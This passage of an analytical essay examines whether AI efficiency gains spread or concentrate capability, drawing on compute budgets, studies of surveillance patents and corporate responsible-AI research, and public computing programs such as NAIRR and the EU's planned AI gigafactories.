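An equal gain in efficiency doesn't change the ratio between two budgets, but the gap between budgets is growing. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for the same four companies in 2025. Some of this money goes to things other than AI. But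 if the richest company's training budget grew at the same rate, it would rise from 100,000 times the students' budget to about 180,000 times in one year.

According to the AI Index, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A university that doubles its computing capacity every year therefore has a shrinking share of the total, even though its researchers can do far more than they could before.

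How much this matters depends on how much of the best models' lead comes from compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top scorers at the start and end of the period they studied, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

That is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that better methods have dominated. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they miss much of the recent progress. The researchers also had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind several proprietary models. If those estimates were too high, as Kaplan says the public estimates for Claude are, compute would look more important than it was. But Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded the estimates.

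Both accounts treat compute as important, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use it for experiments to find better methods as well as for the final training run, so even progress that comes from ideas may favor whoever can afford to test the most ideas.

Efficiency gains can also widen the gap directly if a method works better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient for a run of 10^25. The larger run already had 100,000 times as much compute, and the design raises its advantage to the equivalent of about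 364,000 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of difference between the Transformer and the older LSTM. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, the methods they studied may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for very small training runs, but about 3,360-fold at the size of large models in 2023. The larger figure is an extrapolation, so its exact size is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate assumes that everyone gains equally, because they had too little data to test this.

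*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If so, some of the advantage of large scale comes from the field's priorities rather than from the technology itself. Researchers who judged methods by their results on a $10,000 budget might have found different ones.

### When a smaller lead is good enough

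A company can have far more compute than its rivals without having a much more useful product. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that because extra compute brings diminishing returns, models built on small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three, have since shown that this depends on how one measures performance.

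Suppose, for example, that a speech model's error rate halves with each hundredfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better chips and methods. A laboratory with a fixed budget gets ten times as much effective compute each year from shared progress. A company benefits from the same progress and also spends ten times more each year, so its effective compute grows a hundredfold annually. Both start with models that get 20% of words wrong.

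| Years later | Laboratory's error rate | Company's error rate | Gap in percentage points | Words per error, laboratory | Words per error, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5% | 1.25% | 3.75 | 20 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.25% | 0.08% | 1.17 | 80 | 1,280 |

The difference between the company's and the laboratory's error rates grows at first and then shrinks toward zero. But the same error rates also imply that, over those eight years, the company goes from making errors as often as the laboratory to processing 16 times as many words between errors.

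Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. Without a ceiling, it normally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows by a fixed amount every year, so the ratio between two developers' logarithms approaches a constant. The difference between their values of log(log(compute)) therefore also approaches a constant, and a gap remains on any measure that grows at least this fast.

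For a clinic that wants readable notes, the limit on useful performance may matter most. Once a cheap model makes almost no mistakes, a better one is worth little more. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an app that has to recognize only a fixed list of spoken commands, and Fogelson and colleagues note that a budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. But there is no obvious limit for a company that wants software to complete ever longer programming projects without help, and when companies compete for a single contract, even a tiny lead can decide who wins.

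The mathematical result also doesn't show how long a laboratory will take to catch up. One that needs twenty years may lose its funding, staff or customers long before then.

### Reporting the cost beside the score

Readers can't judge whom a method helps unless researchers say what their results cost. Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed making efficiency a common criterion for AI papers alongside accuracy. They wanted researchers to report a "price tag" for finding, training and running a model, and expressed the cost of a result roughly as:

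cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of running the model on one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments used to tune the model. H is easy to overlook, but if one training run costs $1,000 and the team tried 200 settings, the result cost $200,000. The students could afford to repeat the final run, but not to search for the right settings themselves. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also leaves out costs like these.

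Schwartz and colleagues wanted AI research to become more environmentally friendly and more inclusive. A 2025 systematic review, also called *Green AI*, shows that the term is still in use and that researchers still widely cite the 2019 definition. But the definitions it collects mostly emphasize energy and carbon, which leaves out much of what matters for access. A training run on clean electricity can still cost more than a university can afford.

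Leading developers have meanwhile published less about how they build their models. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues found almost no such information in its 2023 publication on GPT-4. OpenAI has shared a record of its progress in the first stage of training, and Kaplan later shared Anthropic's, but he remarks that laboratories rarely release this kind of data.

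### If the best methods stay secret

As long as developers share their methods, efficiency both spreads AI and concentrates it, depending on the measure. A fixed budget buys more capability every year, so access grows in absolute terms. But the richest companies' relative advantage has also grown, mainly because they spend more and possibly because some methods help them more. That advantage matters least for tasks that a cheap model can do well enough.

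Secrecy would weaken the case that efficiency spreads AI. If better methods improve efficiency sixfold a year, the effect on the students depends on how much of the gain reaches them:

| How methods spread | Students' yearly gain | Change in the company's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets them at once | 6 times | None |
| Outsiders get them a year late | 6 times, after the first year | Rises 6 times once, then stays there |
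| Part of each year's gain, worth 2.4 times, stays secret for good | 2.4 times | Rises 2.4 times every year, or about 15 times in three years |
| All of them stay secret for good | None | Rises 6 times every year, or 216 times in three years |

Delaying publication is much less harmful than permanent secrecy. Pilz and colleagues say that unpublished methods still spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. Fogelson and colleagues add that on measures with a ceiling, small developers will eventually catch up if the field shares some progress, although it may take them much longer.

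Mertens and colleagues find that private advantages are already substantial. Differences between companies explain 14–18% of the variation in models' scores, after allowing for compute and release date. DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently, which is surprising given DeepSeek's reputation. These figures may reflect better data or help from a larger "teacher" model as well as better algorithms. A model tuned to do well on this kind of test would also look efficient.

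Company-specific techniques contributed about as much as shared progress to making small models cheaper, but much less to the best scores. Secrecy could therefore do the most damage in small models, where efficiency has been the greatest help to small developers. If a company publishes a small model's weights without its training method, outsiders can use that model but can't make the next one as cheaply.

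Outsiders have trouble measuring how much companies hold back. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of what they had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

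## What the public gains and loses

Cheaper and more accurate models matter to the public because people can use them, and because companies and governments can use them on people. The critics and the defenders often mean different things by "public benefit", so one has to decide what counts as a benefit before comparing their views with the evidence.

### Four meanings of the public interest

Suppose a company finally sells the clinic a dictation system for its patients' language. The doctors like it and renew the contract, so it serves the public in the sense that its users are satisfied. Someone else might value it because it meets a need the market had ignored for years. A lawyer might ask about rights, such as whether the patients agreed to have their voices used to train the system. And a patient might ask who decided what the system records and who keeps the recordings.

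| Meaning of public interest | Evidence for it | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | People choose the product and keep using it | Harm to people who never chose it |
| Needs the market does not pay for | People with little money get something that works | Whether they would rather have had something else |
| Rights | Consent, privacy and equal treatment | How much good the product does |
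| A say in decisions | Affected people can change the product or refuse it | Whether they decide well |

Meeting a public need can conflict with respecting people's rights and with what they would vote for. Suppose a clinic needs a machine learning system, and the quickest way to build it is to record consultations without asking. This would meet the need but violate the patients' rights. If the patients had a vote, they might reject the system and ask for another nurse.

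### Whose values a system carries

Companies and researchers often describe a system as "ethical" or "for social good" without saying what they mean. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that people should ask whose values a system carries instead of whether it is ethical.

LaCroix and Luccioni mainly criticize the idea of scoring machines on ethics. In the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game from MIT, players choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and some researchers have proposed using dilemmas of this kind as benchmarks. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the answers record what people say they would choose, which doesn't establish what a car ought to do. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, so there is no agreed right answer to score against. A benchmark would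 need moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Even if there are, a machine will eventually face a situation unlike anything in the test.

LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to say instead that a model fits a stated set of values in a stated context. Readers can then ask who holds those values. Even someone who is sure that we should maximize utility has to say whose utility counts. Suppose the right thing for a self-driving car to do is to swerve into a barrier, killing its passenger but saving five pedestrians. Buyers may well prefer a car that always protects the passenger, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one. That car could satisfy every customer and still be worse for the public, which includes the pedestrians.

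By this argument, no score can certify a system as ethical, but tests can still serve moral purposes. People who disagree about whether moral facts exist can agree that dictation software shouldn't garble one group's words twice as often as another's, and they can measure whether it does. Disclosing values lets outsiders see what they are arguing about, though it doesn't make the values good. A company that sells face recognition to the police could state its values honestly and still have bad ones. LaCroix and Luccioni propose, among other things, that papers report any changes made during a company's internal review, so that readers would know when an employer had softened a conclusion.

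### What users, scientists and patients gain

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This is evidence that a very large number of people benefit, although demand for a product doesn't prove that it benefits its users. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person benefits, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as a blind person who has a chatbot read out the mail every morning.

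There are better measurements for scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half used AI every day. Scientists use chatbots mainly for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialized models for jobs such as predicting protein structures.

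A saving of seven hours is large, but the scientists estimated it themselves, and Google and Google DeepMind ran the study with MIT. Scientists also spend a good deal of time checking what AI produces. And hours measure the work that goes into science rather than its results. Suppose a project takes ten months, four at a desk and six in a laboratory. If AI halves the desk work, the project still takes eight months, only a fifth less. Consistent with this, about 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Stanford HAI also notes that testing ideas by experiment remains slow and expensive.

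The scientists also reported a shift toward safer questions. Critics have a similar worry about machine learning, where researchers tend to pick problems on which they can show progress. If AI makes some questions much easier to answer than others, other sciences may shift in the same way.

AI may also influence which questions scientists think of. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists often asked the chatbot what to investigate when exploring new directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when working out a specific question. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had signed up for the product, and OpenAI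 conducted the study, so this figure measures enthusiasm among users.

MAI-DxO is a medical diagnostic system in which several AI agents, acting as doctors, propose diagnoses, order tests and debate with one another. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

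The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that the hard cases numbered 304 and that physicians without reference materials got only 22% right. 박 also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. The objection is fair for patients who can see specialists, but a generalist is the right comparison for patients whose only doctor is a generalist, and the system might help those patients most.

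However, the test was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not show whether patients fare better. A correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and someone acts on the diagnosis in time. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that could provide this evidence.

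Microsoft's benchmark also complicates the critics' account of how companies define performance, because it measures more than diagnostic accuracy. It also estimates the cost of the tests a system orders, which patients and insurers care about too, so a system can't look good merely by ordering every available scan.

### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Three members of the team that studied the field's values, Pratyusha Kalluri, William Agnew and Abeba Birhane, went on to study where the field's results end up, focusing on computer vision, the branch of AI that gets information from pictures and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 CVPR conference papers published between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite such papers. The journal Nature published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers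 surveillance technology*.

Six people read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cite them, including their figures, and recorded the most personal kind of data each technology extracts.

| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36 | 38 |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18 | 16 |
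| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9 | 13 |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. Some of the documents are explicit about control, including a patent that mentions automated patrol of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. The readers also looked for technologies that guarantee people control over their own data, and found none.

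The study found that researchers often call people "objects". One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". Another paper never mentions people in its text, but tiny print in a figure lists "person" among its object classes. Of the study's findings, this is the most closely linked to the argument about values, because a researcher who improves "object detection" can report a better score without discussing what it means to detect a person.

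The categories are very broad, though. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. A program that recognizes furniture in an office falls under human spaces, and a car that brakes for a pedestrian has to detect a human body. The 71% figure for papers about bodies and body parts is therefore more informative than the 90% figure, but it still includes work that protects people. The readers settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed beforehand.

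For the full set of patents, the team used a computer search. It counted a patent as a surveillance patent if the text contained any one of 57 words or phrases. Comparing eight years of the 1990s with eight of the 2010s gives these results:

| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Papers cited in at least one patent | 664 | 2,327 |
| Share of these cited in a surveillance patent | 50% | 79% |
| Number cited in a surveillance patent | about 332 | about 1,838 |

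The number in the last row rose about 5.5-fold. Most of that increase comes from the 3.5-fold growth in papers cited by at least one patent, and the rest comes from the higher share.

The search words are the weakest part of the study. They include "surveillance" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "face", "office", "street" and "recommend". As described, the search would count a patent that contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store". But if a word is misleading in 20% of the patents that contain it, there is an 11% chance that all ten will look fine, so a few of the 57 words are likely to be unreliable and still pass this check. A long patent also has more chances to contain one of the words, so if patents grew longer over the period, the share would have risen even without a change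 in their purpose.

Other errors make the numbers too low. The citation database includes only about 78% of the links between papers and patents, and for a few patents the software could search only the abstract.

Kalluri and colleagues write that surveillance patents "use" the papers, but a citation may only mention earlier work. A patent also does not show that anyone built or sold the invention, since it only gives its owner the right to stop others from doing so. Governments and companies can also build surveillance systems and keep them secret instead of patenting them. The patents are therefore good evidence of what inventors thought the research could be used for, but not of how much surveillance there is. Evidence of actual harm has to come from individual cases, and the preprint mentions at least four wrongful arrests in the United States following face recognition, all of Black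 men.

The study suggests that companies share the blame with universities and governments. Elite universities and big tech both produced many of the cited papers. Of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. Computer vision also has roots in military work, and its customers include armies, police forces and border agencies. The public's losses come partly from what governments want, so replacing a company's goals with a government's would not automatically protect the public.

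### Companies' research on responsible AI

If companies neglect the public, one would expect them to study the effects of AI less than how to improve it. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) tests this for 1,771 companies with at least one US patent on AI. Ahmed, Das and colleagues collected about 680,000 of the companies' peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 and 5.3 million from 100 leading universities. They trained a program to pick out papers on responsible AI, meaning research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects. The program was right on 92.4% of the 500 papers they checked by hand.

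Of the 519 companies that had published AI research, 34.5% had published some on responsible AI. Responsible AI made up a smaller share of AI research at the 100 most active companies than at 100 universities. Similarly, between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading AI conferences but stayed between about 20% and 23% at three conferences on responsible AI.

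Companies differ greatly in how much responsible-AI research they publish. IBM, Google and Microsoft published it at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most cited papers from the three specialist conferences had a company author, a much higher share than among all papers from those conferences. The companies that do this work therefore have a lot of influence over it.

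Companies also choose different topics from academics. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 papers by company authors alone with those of 10,408 by academics alone. The company papers were more often about explainable AI (ways to make a model's decisions understandable) and less often about human rights or the environment. Both groups wrote about privacy. A company can build explanations into a product, whereas a paper on human rights may conclude that it shouldn't sell the product at all. The capture argument would explain this difference, but so would companies simply hiring engineers rather than philosophers.

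Ahmed and colleagues also found that US patents cited 396 academic papers on responsible AI and 15,236 on conventional AI. They conclude that companies rarely draw on responsible-AI research when they develop products. But there are far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite, so the raw counts may exaggerate the gap. The study counted at least 10,408 academic papers on responsible AI, or about 40,000 including those the team found by keyword. Patents therefore cited between 1% and 4% of them, compared with 3% of all the academic papers in the study. The rate for conventional AI papers alone would be a better comparison, and it could well be higher.

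Patents are also a poor measure of restraint, because a team that decides not to release a face recognition product has nothing to patent. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that companies apply such research in other ways, and mention IBM's free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, which has more than 70 measures of fairness. The count also leaves out research that companies release without peer review, an omission that matters for safety work at firms such as Anthropic.

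### Languages without tests

LaCroix and Luccioni cite a survey of research on gender bias in language models, by Karolina Stańczak and Isabelle Augenstein, which found that this research mostly deals with one language at a time, often only English. So even research meant to protect people often neglects other languages. Many languages mark gender in places where English does not, so a test for bias written in English may miss the problem in Arabic or Hindi, and translating the test is not enough to fix this. Speakers of smaller languages can end up with models that work less well and no measurements of the gap.

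According to Stanford HAI, training on text produced by other AI systems has shown promise for languages with little data, at least in small or specialized models. A laboratory could then build a useful model without finding millions of sentences written by people. It would still need native speakers to check whether the generated sentences sound natural.

### What outsiders cannot check

The leading models have become harder for the public to scrutinize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the training code for most notable models, and they no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive ones. Outsiders can still estimate how much compute these models used. Reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, which Stanford HAI attributes to missing reports rather than an end to growth.

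Secrecy about training data makes both harms and benefits harder to verify. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on recordings without consent can't inspect the data. Confirming a medical benefit is also difficult, because journals publish cases with their answers, and a model tested on those cases may have read the answers during training. A tester can avoid this problem by using only cases published after the training data ended, if the developer discloses the cutoff date.

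Developers have reasons for secrecy, because rivals could copy a published method and criminals might rebuild and misuse a powerful model. But these reasons don't justify everything that companies withhold. A company could state where its training data came from without releasing the data, and an independent auditor could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement.

### Why gains and losses do not cancel out

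Subtracting a technology's total harms from its total benefits ignores who receives each. If face recognition saves ten million people two seconds each time they unlock a phone, and each does this 50 times a day, together they save about 278,000 hours a day. If the same technology leads the police to arrest the wrong person, who spends 30 hours in a cell, the hours saved still far exceed the hours lost. Yet hardly anyone would tell the prisoner that the arrest was worth it, because the time saved went to other people.

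Economists sometimes answer that a change is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The phone users could afford to compensate the prisoner, but they might not do so. If the public interest is defined in terms of rights, compensation wouldn't make the arrest acceptable anyway.

Other harms affect people who may not use AI at all. Stanford HAI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted about 72,800 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that answering questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o may use more water in a year than 12 million people need for drinking. These harms may be acceptable given the benefits to a billion users, but a farmer who competes with a nearby data center for water bears more of them than a programmer in another country.

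The other difficulty is that nobody can observe research that did not happen. Kalluri and colleagues could count surveillance patents because inventors filed them. Even a complete record of the field's output would omit the system that the two students might have built for the clinic, because it led to no paper or patent and no user noticed its absence.

The same is true of the benefits. Crediting companies with the seven hours that scientists save each week requires knowing what tools those scientists would have had if universities or governments had led the field. They might have had a similar tool a few years later, a worse one, or one better suited to laboratory work.

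Researchers can look for missing work indirectly, for example by asking several hundred clinics which tools they lack and then searching the literature for attempts to build each one. If the clinics often named tools that hardly anyone had tried to build, that would be evidence of neglect. It would not show how well those tools would have worked, and some may lack papers because researchers tried to build them, failed and never published.

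## Can public institutions set different objectives?

The two students had little to gain professionally from building the clinic's system, and they could not easily have paid for it. Some reformers want conferences and funders to reward different work, and others want to give computing power and data to people outside the large companies. Klosowski (2026) argues in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that these institutions know which questions matter on a ward or in a laboratory, and that access to model-building tools would give them more say in which problems AI addresses. Klosowski founded a venture that works on shared AI infrastructure, and so is partly arguing for that venture's line of business.

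Both remedies assume that researchers would pursue other goals if they could. But if they pursue accuracy and scale because this works, they will use free computers to do more of the same research, and will fill in a form about social effects without changing their goals. Conferences, governments and non-profits have tried enough of these ideas to provide some evidence of their effects.

### Asking authors about consequences

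In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, good and bad. Authors who thought the question did not apply to their work could say so. The organizers replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later.

In 2021, Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analyzed a sample of the statements. These covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, and varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all the statements, concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) cites that work in calling impact statements and ethics checklists inadequate and lacking in critical depth. It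 argues that these tools encourage authors to treat social concerns as limitations to disclose, and that conferences enforce them loosely.

Studies of the statements show what authors wrote, but not whether they later chose different projects. Birhane and colleagues found that 98% of highly cited papers from before the requirement mentioned no possible harm. A rule that makes everyone discuss harm could lower that figure in a single year without changing any of the research. A better test would compare the next few projects of researchers who had to write a statement in 2020 with those of similar researchers who published at conferences without the rule. The share of AI papers on societal questions showed no clear trend between 2014 and 2024, so the field-wide evidence shows no sign of a large effect.

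The checklist requires even less writing. Each item has a question, an answer such as "Yes", and a short justification. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), which is about using AI agents to predict public opinion on data center projects, includes a completed checklist. It answers yes to the question of whether the research follows the NeurIPS code of ethics, and the justification is one sentence repeating that it does. The answer about computing resources is more useful because it identifies the main cost as paying for access to language models and points readers to the amounts.

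NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, so Kou and colleagues overgeneralize when they describe such measures as recommended but not required. Authors may still answer "No" to a question if they explain why. The checklist probably does more for reproducibility than for social questions. Under its guidelines, authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more compute than the paper reports. This extra compute is one of the hidden costs that Schwartz and colleagues wanted to expose with their "price tag", and readers can use the disclosure to judge who could afford to repeat the work.

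### Making authors defend their promises

Kou and colleagues would go further and require evidence for promises about a method's effects on society. A paper may claim that a face recognition method is convenient, or that a speech method will widen access to health care, but support the claim with only an accuracy score. They call the difference between such promises and what happens the claim-reality gap. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom the police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error.

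A common objection is that machine learning researchers are not trained to judge social effects. Kou and colleagues respond that they don't expect anyone to become a social scientist, and that outside pressure can improve science. In the 1980s, for example, AIDS activists criticized drug trials for using very uniform groups of patients. Scientists ended up with two valid ways to run trials, the traditional one and one closer to how doctors treat people in practice.

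Another reply is that authors could delete the promises. Kou and colleagues think this would achieve little, because funders, reviewers and the public would still assume the work is useful. This argument is less convincing. If the students wrote only that their method gets 4 words in 100 wrong on an English benchmark, some readers might still imagine a clinic using it, but the students would not have encouraged them to.

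The change that Kou and colleagues propose is modest. They want researchers to collect the social claims that papers make, sort them into types, and work out what evidence usually supports each type. Authors could then draw a diagram linking each claim to its evidence. One precedent is the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference, which for more than three decades has published work on deployed systems with measurable benefits. The larger conferences also have tracks for applied work, but Kou and colleagues say that papers in those tracks still tend to rely only on benchmarks. They also cite a group of computer networking researchers who tried to frame innovation in less technical terms. Reviewers repeatedly rejected the group's papers as irrelevant or trivial, and the group compromised on how it presented the work's effect on society.

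Nobody has yet tried the proposal at a large conference, and it could backfire. Showing that a dictation system helps patients requires a study in real clinics, which costs far more than producing a benchmark score. Microsoft can arrange a trial at a Boston hospital, but two doctoral students usually can't, so under a strict rule only the richest laboratories might be able to make social claims. A gentler version would let authors say that a method might help clinics if they also say they have not tested it in one.

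### Public computing time in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 and announced a permanent operations center in September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. That money pays for coordination, a web portal, training and support, not a large new stock of chips. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

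The federally supported hardware listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is modest. Its most powerful Nvidia chips, the H100 and Grace Hopper models, total 1,360 across five systems, and there are about 2,100 older ones. Some of the machines also serve other national programs.

The students could apply with a proposal of at most three pages. They would have to work at an eligible organization in the United States, use the resources within 12 months, and make their results openly available. At least two reviewers would consider how well the project fits the program's focus areas, whether it is feasible, whether the team needs the resources, and how much relevant experience it has. The last criterion favors people who have already used large computers. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop,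 2025) lists a lack of demonstrated experience at a similar scale as a common weakness of proposals. Newcomers can avoid this problem by requesting a small start-up allocation, which takes about two weeks to approve and lasts up to three months.

NAIRR can give a successful applicant enough computing time for a serious research project, but not enough to build a rival to the leading models. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample proposals asks for 50,000 hours on graphics chips. That time is worth $100,000 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its V3 model. This is ten times the training budget of the students' imaginary laboratory, but less than 2% of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

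NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team that is training a model on a dataset of more than 134 million images to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, and another that is working on radiation treatment plans for cervical cancer. Other teams look for security flaws in AI coding assistants and study how language models process information internally. NSF chose these examples to make the program look good, so they don't show what a typical project is, but they do show that researchers with public computing time pursue goals other than record scores.

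Who gets the computing time is less clear. NAIRR promises equal access whatever the size of an institution, and it has reached all 50 states. Older national programs also promised broad access, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users on national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the time. Free computing doesn't help researchers whose teaching leaves them no time to write a proposal. Allen and Taufer also point to a $293 million call for AI research from the US Department of Energy, with a first deadline about six weeks after it opened. Small colleges often can't respond that fast, unlike universities with grant offices and established partners.

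### How quickly the goals changed

NAIRR also shows how easily a government can revise its objectives. In its first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot put safe, secure and trustworthy AI ahead of health care and the environment. It asked for work on testing AI systems, improving accuracy while controlling bias, protecting privacy, and making sure that models are consistent with societal values.

By September 2025 the program had new focus areas, which Michael and Middelkoop list as AI methods for scientific discovery and for better interpretability, security and trust, automation, combining sensitive data from several sources, simulations, open-source tools, and workforce training. Interpretability and security remain from the earlier list, but bias and societal values no longer appear. The clinic project would probably have fitted the earlier list a little better, although reviewers can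 consider work outside the focus areas under both.

A public program can therefore set objectives that a company would not choose, and then drop them less than two years later. A researcher who had planned a five-year project on bias in speech recognition would have seen the priorities change before the project was half finished. Companies change direction too, but reformers usually present public funding as more dependable.

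### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". According to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about 70 times the number of top-end chips on NAIRR's list. DW (2026) puts the total investment at over €30 billion (about $34 billion), with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. That total is about 5% of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 alone.

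Much of the money is planned but not yet committed. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. Most of the public share is due to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In November the organizers moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 because some governments had not finished approving their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers.

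Industry will lead the AI gigafactory projects. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes public money as an "anchor customer". Governments commit to buying computing time, which makes it less risky for investors to pay for the rest. Under guidance that EuroHPC JU published before the call, a host country at least matches the EU's contribution and pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. In return, the EU and the country receive a percentage of the capacity for five years, and each country decides how to use its share.

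That last rule matters most for the field's objectives. One government could reserve its hours for hospitals and minority languages, and another could give them to start-ups that want to build chatbots. The call lists researchers and public authorities among the intended users but focuses particularly on start-ups and smaller businesses. A note from the Council of the European Union on the draft regulation describes the beneficiaries of access time as "essentially start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Favouring these businesses would spread computing power to more companies but would not necessarily change what they use it for.

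Critics ask what the public gets for its money. Social Europe argues that the state lowers the risk while private firms stand to capture much of the value, and that public financing should carry public-interest conditions. A research brief described in the University of Copenhagen's *AI gigafactories require political decisions* (2026) finds a lack of broad democratic debate about what the facilities are for. When Science|Business reported on doubts about demand, the European Commission pointed to an "overwhelming response" from 76 groups interested in helping to set up gigafactories. But interest in building the facilities doesn't show how many researchers or businesses would use them.

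### Reserving time for neglected work

A government that hands out computing time without conditions may simply pay for more of what companies already do. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore propose that public programs support research that industry is likely to neglect. They name four kinds:

- work that makes large models easier to examine and understand
- work on safety, security and robustness
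- open models for needs that don't pay, such as neglected tropical diseases, public health and languages with little data
- risky research that combines ideas from different fields

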